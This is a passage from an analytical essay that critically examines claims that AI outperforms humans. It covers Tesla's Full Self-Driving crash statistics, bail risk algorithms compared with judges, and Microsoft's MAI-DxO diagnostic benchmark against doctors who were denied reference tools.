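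The error inflates only the national crash rate, so roughly the same correction should apply to Tesla's later claims. "Seven times safer" becomes about 2.3 times safer, or 57 percent fewer crashes instead of 85 percent. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, which the correction reduces to about three times fewer.

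The correction also cuts the highway figure for Teslas without FSD from 3.3 to about 1.1, which would make them hardly safer than the average American car. This estimate is rough because Benedetti's correction covers all roads together, but it fits Koopman's observation that Teslas have "lackluster" insurance records for injury and medical claims.

The national rate excludes crashes in which no vehicle needs towing, so Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) overstates the mismatch when it describes the rate as including minor fender benders.

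### Older cars and uncounted crashes

Benedetti doesn't conclude that FSD is three times as safe, partly because the average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle. Many older cars lack automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, which newer cars of most makes now have.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies prepared to support European approval, gives some idea of how much these features matter. Early Teslas without them had two to three times as many major collisions per mile as later Teslas with them, depending on the type of road. People drove the cars themselves in both groups. If the average American car were like an early Tesla, the remaining threefold advantage would shrink to a factor of between 1 and 1.5.

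Tesla treats its early cars as a stand-in for the average car, but they can't show how much of FSD's advantage comes from newer cars. On highways, both seem to go about 1.5 million miles between major collisions. The figures match only because Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag deploys for its own cars, and crashes in which a vehicle is towed for everyone else's. If airbag deployment were the test for both, the average car would go about 4.5 million miles, three times as far as the early Teslas.

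Tesla also leaves out some crashes that may involve FSD. It attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that happen within thirty seconds of its use. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. Koopman replies that a surprised driver can take much longer to react. The longer window would also include some crashes in which FSD played no part, so it isn't obviously the right one for a crash rate, but it would be useful to know how much the rate differs between the two.

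Other crashes never reach Tesla's database. A severe impact can destroy the equipment that sends the report, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. These may be too few to change the overall crash rate much, but they would have a larger effect on a death rate, which Tesla doesn't publish for FSD.

Unreported human crashes bias the comparison against Tesla, as they do against Waymo, though the bias is probably smaller for crashes that require a tow truck.

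Outsiders can't calculate a figure that corrects for these objections. They would need crash rates for similar cars on similar roads, the number of crashes between five and thirty seconds after FSD was last on, and a count of the crashes in which the car sent no data. Tesla publishes only summary figures and redacts the crash details it files with NHTSA. The claimed "10 times safer" is reduced to about three times, and further corrections of unknown size would mostly lower it more.

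### Tesla's comparison with its own cars

Tesla answers much of this by saying that the "most direct and statistically valid comparison" is between FSD and manually driven Teslas, and that the national average merely supports the same conclusion. The comparison with manually driven Teslas is much better because all the cars are Teslas, the same sensors record their crashes, and airbag deployments are counted the same way in both groups. Crashes that send no data are also missing from both.

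Tesla audited the data with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. They cover North America from January to October 2025:

| Major collisions per million miles | Manual Teslas with safety features | Teslas on FSD | Manual rate divided by FSD rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.213 | 0.118 | 1.8 |
| Arterial roads | 0.459 | 0.144 | 3.2 |
| Urban collector roads | 0.760 | 0.383 | 2.0 |
| Local streets | 0.999 | 0.597 | 1.7 |

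Across all roads, manually driven Teslas had 2.5 times the crash rate of Teslas on FSD. But 63 percent of FSD miles were on highways, where crashes are rarer, compared with 46 percent of manual miles. On the roads where people used FSD, manually driven Teslas would have had about 750 major collisions, roughly twice the 382 that Teslas on FSD had.

Luck can't explain a gap this large. The five-second rule probably can't either. The longer window would have to add about 370 crashes to close the gap, and that is almost as many as Tesla counted.

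The more serious problem is that drivers choose when to use FSD. Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust its fleet data for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and that the results are associations rather than proof of cause. The FSD figures also come only from cars with a recent version of Tesla's computer, while the manual group includes older cars.

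A hypothetical example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose FSD has no effect on safety, but glare, rain or heavy traffic makes a fifth of all miles hard, and hard miles have five times the crash rate of easy ones. If people use FSD only on easy miles, it will appear 1.8 times as safe as manual driving, the same advantage it has on highways in the table. In practice, people will also use it on some hard miles. If a tenth of the FSD miles were hard, the false advantage would fall to about 1.3. Selection could therefore explain much of the difference, but it would have to be strong to explain all of it.

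Tesla's tests in Europe avoid some of this problem but are too small to show whether supervised FSD is safer than manual driving. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles on FSD in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system. At the North American rate, manually driven Teslas would average only 0.4 major collisions over that distance.

### Giving the software credit for the driver

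Even a perfect comparison with manually driven Teslas would not show that FSD drives better than a person, because there is a person in both groups. The FSD figures measure the performance of a human-AI team, so they can't be used as the record of the AI alone.

Drivers correct some of FSD's mistakes before they become crashes. Two former employees told Reuters they had seen videos of drivers taking over at the last second when FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. If the driver stops in time, the mistake adds nothing to the crash count, and the miles before it still count in FSD's favour.

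These rescues could be extremely rare and still determine whether the software is safer than a person. Teslas on FSD have about 0.2 major collisions per million miles. Suppose drivers prevent one more per million miles. Without their intervention, the rate would be 1.2, about three times that of people driving Teslas themselves on the same mix of roads. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would prevent such a crash about once in 77 years, so most owners would never do so and might reasonably feel that the car drives itself.

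Researchers would need to know how often drivers take over, and what would have happened if they hadn't, to estimate how FSD would perform without supervision. Tesla tracks miles between interventions, and former employees say two large screens in its Utah office displayed the figure. One said it went "up and down like the stock market". Tesla does not publish the figure, according to Electrek.

Sharing the driving with FSD may also help the driver. Tesla found that its monitoring system recorded a third as many signs of fatigue per highway mile when FSD was on. FSD may make driving less tiring, or tired people may use it less. Drivers may also sometimes take over needlessly and cause crashes that FSD would have avoided. The crash rate for supervised driving doesn't establish whether the driver adds safety, but it also doesn't justify removing the driver.

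In its European submission, Tesla attributes the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over, and says that judging FSD by its manoeuvres alone would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design". Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics and then, within a month or two, let people text while driving. But those statistics came from drivers who had to keep watching the road, which Tesla still required six months after he said this.

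### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla also runs robotaxis, which use a modified version of FSD and began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. By Tesla's figures, the average American has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash four times as often.

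This comparison is mismatched in the opposite direction, because the robotaxi count includes contacts at 1 and 2 miles an hour, whereas Tesla records a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 5 miles an hour almost instantly. Three of the five most recent robotaxi crashes happened at 4 miles an hour or less. If only two in five of all 14 crashes met Tesla's definition, five or six would count, compared with the three or four expected for an average driver. Those numbers are too small to show that the robotaxis were worse.

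Still, the record doesn't support a claim that the robotaxis were safer, even with a safety monitor in the front of each car during this period. Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026, and Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, or about one every 80,000 miles. That count also includes minor contacts, and in at least some of Tesla's robotaxi crashes a remote employee was driving, usually because the car had stopped or couldn't proceed. Those crashes were partly human error, but they happened because the software had needed a person to take over.

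### What regulators have been able to check

Tesla has presented the disputed national comparison to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). After RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD, a Tesla policy manager told Swedish officials by email that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries. These are annual figures for the United States, calculated as if a Tesla on FSD replaced every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and each was at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures", according to Carscoops.

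NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment. On June 16, 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about the Reuters findings. They asked whether the agency had evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer, whether it had requested the data behind them, and why it lets Tesla redact its crash reports (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They also asked what the agency thinks of the five-second window and the crashes in which the car sends no data.

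The senators point out that NHTSA collects crash reports but doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Without the mileage, the agency can't calculate a crash rate or check one that a company advertises. The senators want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, road types and the method behind any public safety claim. NHTSA says its reporting system was meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies' safety records, and the senators reply that this confirms the problem.

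They asked for answers by July 6. NHTSA said it had received the letter and was reviewing it (Kirkham, 2026), and no fuller answer appears to be public.

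## Bail algorithms against judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand a deposit of money, or order detention. To decide, the judge has to predict whether the defendant, if released, would miss a court date or, in many places, commit a new crime. Guilt and punishment aren't supposed to affect the decision.

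Bail is an obvious candidate for the better-than-human argument. The task is a prediction, judges make it millions of times a year, and the human baseline looks weak. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* describes bail judges as mostly untrained and deciding on the spot, with limited information and little or no contact with the defendant. It also cites an estimate that detention costs a defendant about $30,000 in lost earnings and government benefits.

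### The missing outcomes

A car crash is noticed whoever was driving, but a judge's mistake can go unnoticed forever. If a judge jails someone who would have come back to court, nobody finds out, because the court can only see whether released defendants come back. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, meaning that the judges' decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records on paper. Judges release 60 of them, and 12 of the 60 miss a court date, which is 20 percent. An algorithm trained on these cases learns that people with this record carry a 20 percent risk, and it recommends releasing all 100. Whether that is good advice depends on how the judges chose the 40 they jailed:

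- They may have chosen for reasons unrelated to risk, such as their mood or the defendant's skin colour. The 40 are then just like the 60, so 8 of them would miss court, and the algorithm is right about the risk.
- They may have noticed something that isn't in the record, for instance that a defendant had just lost his home. The 40 may then be much riskier. If 18 of them would miss court, the true risk is 30 in 100, and following the algorithm leads to half again as many missed dates as it predicted.

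The court's data are the same in both cases, so they show only that between 12 and 52 of the 100 would have missed court.

In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), the algorithm should estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of a missed court date given the record, but it learns P(Y = 1 | X, released), the same probability among released defendants. More data of the same kind won't close this gap, and for some defendants, such as those legally ineligible for bail, there may be no released cases to learn from. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates of an algorithm's results can be badly biased when judges act on information missing from the data, as they probably do.

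### The New York simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to get round this problem. The five researchers used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to train an algorithm that combines many small decision trees into a single risk estimate. One of them, Mullainathan, later argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people.

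Their method relies on some judges being more lenient than others, and on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. In an invented example, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 14 miss court. The researchers take the 90 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and count as jailed the 10 with the highest risk predicted by the algorithm. If 6 of those 10 were among the 18 who missed court, that leaves 80 releases and 12 missed dates. The algorithm's choices then lead to as many people jailed as the strict judge's, with two fewer missed dates, and the researchers don't have to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

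The trick can test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge did, but it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even the lenient judge had jailed. Simulating those releases requires estimating how those people would have behaved from the records of similar people who were released, which brings back the selective labels problem.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so "crime" here mostly means a missed court date, but every category of crime fell, including violent crime. At best, a court with 1,000 people in jail and 1,000 missed dates could keep jailing 1,000 people and have about 753 missed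 dates, or jail 581 people and still have 1,000 missed dates.

Kleinberg and colleagues also report that the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. This finding is about what a designer could choose to do, so a court that bought a risk score without asking for smaller disparities might not get them.

### Why the simulation doesn't predict the effect of deployment

The simulation replaces the judge, but courts have generally given judges a score and left the decision to them. The gain therefore depends on whether judges follow the score and in which cases they depart from it. Many deployed scores are also simple point systems, although this may matter less than expected. In one large city, simple scores predicted misconduct about as well as the kind of algorithm Kleinberg and colleagues built.

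A judge's decisions may also reflect her own preferences, or facts missing from the data, rather than bad predictions, as UChicago Crime Lab (2024) notes in its reanalysis of the New York data. The reanalysis used a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that tests whether accurate predictions, combined with some set of preferences and extra information, could explain her decisions. If not, she must be predicting badly. Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York judges make such systematic mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The other judges may be making them too, but their decisions don't prove it.

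### What judges did with the scores

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that pretrial release in Kentucky rose by 4 percentage points after the state introduced a risk assessment tool. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the tool's recommendations. A simulation that assumed judges would follow them would therefore have predicted about nine times the actual increase.

Stevenson and Doleac also studied felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received risk scores too. In an early version of the study, they reported that high-scoring defendants got longer sentences and low-scoring ones got shorter ones, but reoffending didn't clearly fall, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The final version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Judges departed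 from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests they were pursuing other goals. Sentencing judges are allowed to do that, so the Virginia result is weaker evidence of bad judgment than a similar result for bail would be.

Recommendations can also change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared Kentucky cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they didn't. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed bail decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 percent more common. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation protects judges, because if a defendant they release commits a crime, they can point out that the official tool recommended release.

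Judges seem to use harsh recommendations in the same way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely, just before the vote, to follow a recommendation to detain. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

Judges don't apply risk tools evenly across defendants, and a test of the software alone would miss the effects. Albright found that the racial gap in detention grew after Kentucky introduced its tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises the two causes Albright identified. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot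 application* describes an experiment with written case descriptions in which risk scores lowered an affluent defendant's chance of incarceration from 59.5 to 44.4 percent but raised a relatively poor defendant's from 45.8 to 61.2 percent.

### The judges who improve on the algorithm

Overrides could still be worth having if judges made them for good reasons. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether they do in a large mid-Atlantic city that has given judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. To separate a judge's skill from her strictness, they compared her with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80 percent of defendants, they compare her results with what would happen if the 80 percent with the lowest scores were released. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is stricter will match it exactly,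 so she can do better or worse only by ranking defendants differently.

The algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They again relied on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, one judge releases 85 percent, another 90 and another 95, and that misconduct rises a little at each step. Extending the trend to 100 percent gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if the whole group were released. Without this step, the researchers could conclude only that the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm is between 0 and 98 percent.

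An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15 percent. The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The result held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

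The skilled judges are hard to pick out. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their backgrounds were also similar, except that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups seem to differ in how they use information that the algorithm lacks. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

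The algorithm easily outperforms the status quo in this city, but the best judges, who could see its score, did better than the algorithm alone. A court that automated every decision would probably reduce misconduct, but it would lose what those judges add. It could instead let only judges with a good record override the algorithm, though it would need an analysis like this one to identify them.

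### The Dane County trial

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict this. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on age and nine facts about their criminal history, but not on race or gender. Judges there choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no money up front, and the PSA scores lead to a recommendation of one or the other. The judge saw the PSA in a randomly chosen set of cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of the total, using a slightly updated version of data published earlier by Kosuke Imai and colleagues.

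Randomization solves part of the selective labels problem. In a hypothetical trial, a judge sees risk scores for one group of 1,000 defendants but not for another, and releases 750 from each. Without scores, 120 of those released miss court and 630 appear. With scores, 110 miss court and 640 appear. Because defendants are assigned at random, about the same number in each group would miss court if everyone were released. That number is unknown, but it isn't needed to compare the judge's mistakes. With scores, she releases 10 fewer people who would miss court. She also releases 10 more who would appear, so she must impose cash bail needlessly on about 10 fewer, which makes about 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 defendants.

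In the real trial, the scores made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes. They barely changed how often the judge imposed cash bail, although the judge agreed with the PSA somewhat more often after seeing it:

| Share of cases | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and PSA agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

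No bail decision was made by the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have done. The missing outcomes were mostly for people the PSA would have released but the judge did not. These were fewer than one case in ten, so the range was often narrow enough to be useful. On its own, the PSA would have imposed cash bail needlessly on substantially more people than the judge did, especially people who weren't white. Its overall error rate for violent crime was also significantly higher.

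Ben-Michael and colleagues then gave the facts the PSA uses to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to decide. It was also harsher and less accurate than the judge. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, so this result is weak evidence about them, though a better model would have had only the same facts.

Much of the PSA's disadvantage may come from where the county set the cutoff between the two recommendations. The PSA recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, while the judge imposed it in a quarter, so the PSA was bound to make more of the mistakes that come from harshness. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate. Both findings can therefore be true, because a score can rank defendants better than most judges do even if a county uses it to produce worse recommendations than its judge's own decisions.

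Counting all errors equally also favours leniency when the crime is rare. Only 5 percent of the cases led to a new violent crime, so a judge who released everybody would have a low error rate for violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore varied how much a needless cash bail counts compared with a wrongful release. For violent crime, the judge does better than the PSA if a needless cash bail counts at least 0.35 times as much as a wrongful release. Someone who thinks that one violent crime is worse than three needless cash bails can't tell from these data which does better. The evidence did not favour the PSA alone at any weighting between 0.01 and 100.

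These are interim results from one county, and cash bail isn't the same as jail, since some defendants pay it. But the results agree with the wider literature. Dyevre (2026) reviews that literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cites a large randomized trial in which PSA scores had little effect on detention.

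### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

When a person ignores a score, it matters whether the score was right. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let De-Arteaga and colleagues study this outside the courts. The county's hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts outcomes such as whether the county will later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

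For a time the software misread some of its inputs, often as zero, and so displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they didn't depend on the faulty calculation and their errors weren't fully correlated with the software's. But most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how workers would cope with a severe failure. It also doesn't show that their overrides were good on average. People can be worth keeping as protection against software faults even if, like most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city, they make things worse when the software is working normally.

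### Whether judges' bias excuses the algorithm's

Defenders of bail algorithms often answer a charge of racial bias by saying, correctly, that judges are biased too. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to judges releasing white defendants more often than Black defendants who posed the same risk of misconduct. The paper found evidence both of racial bias and of statistical discrimination, in which a judge uses race as a clue to risk.

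Whether a biased algorithm is an improvement depends partly on how one measures bias. Suppose judges jail 300 of every 1,000 Black defendants and 200 of every 1,000 white ones, while an algorithm would jail 180 and 100. The algorithm would narrow the gap from 10 percentage points to 8 and jail 120 fewer of every 1,000 Black defendants. But Black defendants would be 1.8 times as likely as white ones to be jailed, up from 1.5 times under the judges. Most Black defendants would presumably prefer the algorithm, since it is less likely to jail them.

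The case for the algorithm is much weaker if a court uses it to reduce crime while jailing as many people as before. For each person the algorithm releases whom a judge would have jailed, it jails someone whom a judge would have released. The averages may improve, but the people it newly jails gain nothing from the fact that a judge would have been unfair to someone else. If the algorithm wrongly rates them as dangerous because of their race, they have the same complaint against it that others had against the judge.

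The algorithm may also have learned the judges' bias, though selective labels can push its errors the other way. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, the Black defendants they release are unusually low-risk, and an algorithm trained on them will underestimate the risk of those in jail. That error favours Black defendants. A bigger worry is that new arrests, which the algorithm predicts, and criminal records, which it uses to predict them, both depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. Leaving race out, as the PSA does, doesn't remove this influence. Missed court dates are a cleaner measure because they don't depend on a police officer's decision.

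Mullainathan gives the best reply on the algorithm's behalf, which is that its bias can be measured and corrected. The news organisation ProPublica showed that such bias can be measured when it examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in Broward County, Florida. According to Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), ProPublica found that COMPAS was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but among people who were not arrested again, it had wrongly rated a larger share of the Black defendants as high risk.

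Correcting it is harder, because both findings can hold even when a score means the same thing for everyone. Suppose that, whatever their race, 70 percent of people rated high risk and 30 percent of people rated low risk are arrested again. The score is then wrong about 30 percent of people in any group. In a group of 100 with 50 high ratings, 50 people are not arrested again, and 15 of those 50 (30 percent) were rated high risk. In a group of 100 with only 20 high ratings, 62 people are not arrested again, and 6 of those 62 (about 10 percent) were rated high risk. An engineer can equalise these two rates, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group, but then people with the same score can be treated differently because of their race. People have to decide which kind of equality matters more.

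Judges still decide whether to follow a corrected score, so the uneven overrides in Kentucky would have remained even if the tool had been perfectly fair. A court could prevent them by removing the judge's discretion, but it would then lose the kind of protection that the hotline workers provided.

Human bias can also be measured and may be correctable, contrary to this reply. Arnold and colleagues measured it with court records. Angelova and colleagues identified habits that separate the worst judges from the best, and they suggest training judges to concentrate on the relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail. Nobody has yet shown that such training works, but a court could try it before concluding that an algorithm only has to be less biased than its judges are now.

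## A diagnostic system against doctors without their usual tools

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that MAI-DxO, an experimental diagnostic system, had solved about 85 percent of a set of very hard cases, while experienced doctors had solved about 20 percent. The doctors had worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, whereas the judges in the bail studies decided real cases under their normal working conditions.

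Unlike the bail data, this test has no missing outcomes, because every case has a known diagnosis. The difficulty lies in the human baseline.

### How the test works

The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes detailed accounts of difficult patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 of them into step-by-step exercises:

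1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, and whom antibiotics haven't helped.
2. The doctor or system asks questions and orders tests. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full case file, reveals only what they ask for. If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because "not available" would be a hint that the test was beside the point.
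3. Every order adds to a bill. A round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and test prices come from a large American health system.
4. The doctor or system commits to one diagnosis. Another language model compares it with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

Doctors checked the two language models used as the gatekeeper and the automatic grader. They flagged 8 of 508 gatekeeper answers as possibly inappropriate, but none gave away the diagnosis. They also regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the automatic grader on five, mostly because it had been too strict.

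MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, without MAI-DxO, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

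| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cost-conscious | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy comes from o3 itself, and the panel mainly saves money. The most accurate version of the system, which reached 85 percent, spent more than twice as much as the doctors did, so the claim that the system costs less than doctors applies to a different version.

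The AI figures cover all 304 cases, while the doctors attempted only the newest 56. The system did slightly better on those 56, so including the older cases doesn't inflate its score. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training ended, so memorised answers don't explain its score either.

### Why the doctors couldn't look anything up

Seventeen of the 21 doctors worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. They could take as long as they liked and order any test, but Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other outside sources. In Microsoft's announcement of the results, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) confirm that the doctors had no textbooks or colleagues to consult.

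Nori and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. The journal's cases are online, so a doctor could have found the answer by searching. Some search engines also show AI-generated summaries, and the researchers wanted to measure the doctors' own ability rather than an AI system's. King and Nori call this a "fair comparison to raw human performance".

These are good reasons to keep the doctors off the open web. They don't explain why the doctors couldn't use textbooks, which don't contain the published answers, or talk to a colleague who hadn't read the case.

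Nothing in the description of MAI-DxO gives it a search engine, but the doctors were still at a greater disadvantage without one. Doctors rely on being able to look up what they have forgotten or never learned, so they lose much more in a closed-book test than a language model that absorbed a large part of the medical literature in training.

The result is strong as a measure of reasoning from memory. The doctors questioned the same gatekeeper about the same patients, and the best of them solved only 41 percent of the cases, fewer than GPT-4o, which was already an old model. Current models are much stronger than o3, so a system built today would probably do better.

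The result is much weaker evidence about medical practice. A family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the specialised tests. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could master the full range of these cases, and ask whether the system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team. Hospital teams have an excellent record on these cases because the journal could publish only ones that somebody had diagnosed. That record is no fairer as a baseline, since it leaves out the patients whose doctors never found an answer. The generalists scored 20 percent working alone from memory, but hospitals don't treat such patients that way, so their score is neither the status quo baseline nor the best-practice one.

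The mix of cases is also unlike a clinic's. Every patient in the benchmark is ill, usually with something hard to diagnose, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 people see their doctor about persistent tiredness and two of them have a rare disease. A system that caught both but also suspected a rare disease in 5 percent of the others would send about 50 people for needless tests. It could still get a perfect score on a benchmark that left those people out.

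### Doctors with better tools

Other researchers have compared AI with doctors who could look things up, and AI's lead was smaller. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) didn't need Microsoft's rule because it used a Beijing hospital's private records, whose answers weren't online. In its randomized trial, 76 doctors each diagnosed five patients from memory and then tried the same cases again with help. Doctors who could use the internet but no language models improved their accuracy from 11.5 to 28.0 percent. Those who also had RaDaR, a language model trained on rare diseases, reached 49.4 percent.

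Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each case twice, but it gives a rough idea of how much the closed-book rule lowers doctors' scores. Microsoft's doctors would have solved 36 percent of their cases if searching had added the same 16.5 percentage points to their score, and 48 percent if it had multiplied their score by the same factor. MAI-DxO would still have been well ahead, but by less than four to one.

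Specialists who can use a search engine do better still. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) present DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases, in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*. *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases* reports a comparison of DeepRare with five rare-disease doctors on 163 cases. The doctors each had at least ten years' experience and could search the web but not use AI. DeepRare's first guess was right in 64.4 percent of cases and the doctors' in 54.6 percent, a difference of about 16 patients.

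OpenAI gave its doctors even more freedom in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test of written answers to clinical requests. The doctors answered within their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access, which OpenAI called a "strong baseline", as TechTarget reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that they scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. Without that product, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, so the selection probably didn't favour AI. The scoring may have favoured it, because a checklist of points to mention tends to reward thorough answers, and doctors often write short ones.

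The journal's own experts are another demanding baseline. For each published case, a doctor prepares a talk that works through the possible diagnoses and cites the literature. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, built Dr. CaBot, a system that searches a database of 1.6 million research abstracts and writes the same kind of discussion. Five hospital doctors read its discussions alongside the experts' without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly in only 26 percent of trials, and gave CaBot better marks for quality, justification, citations and engagement. But they were marking a piece of writing, and three of the five were still in training. Their marks don't establish that CaBot found the right diagnosis more often than the experts.

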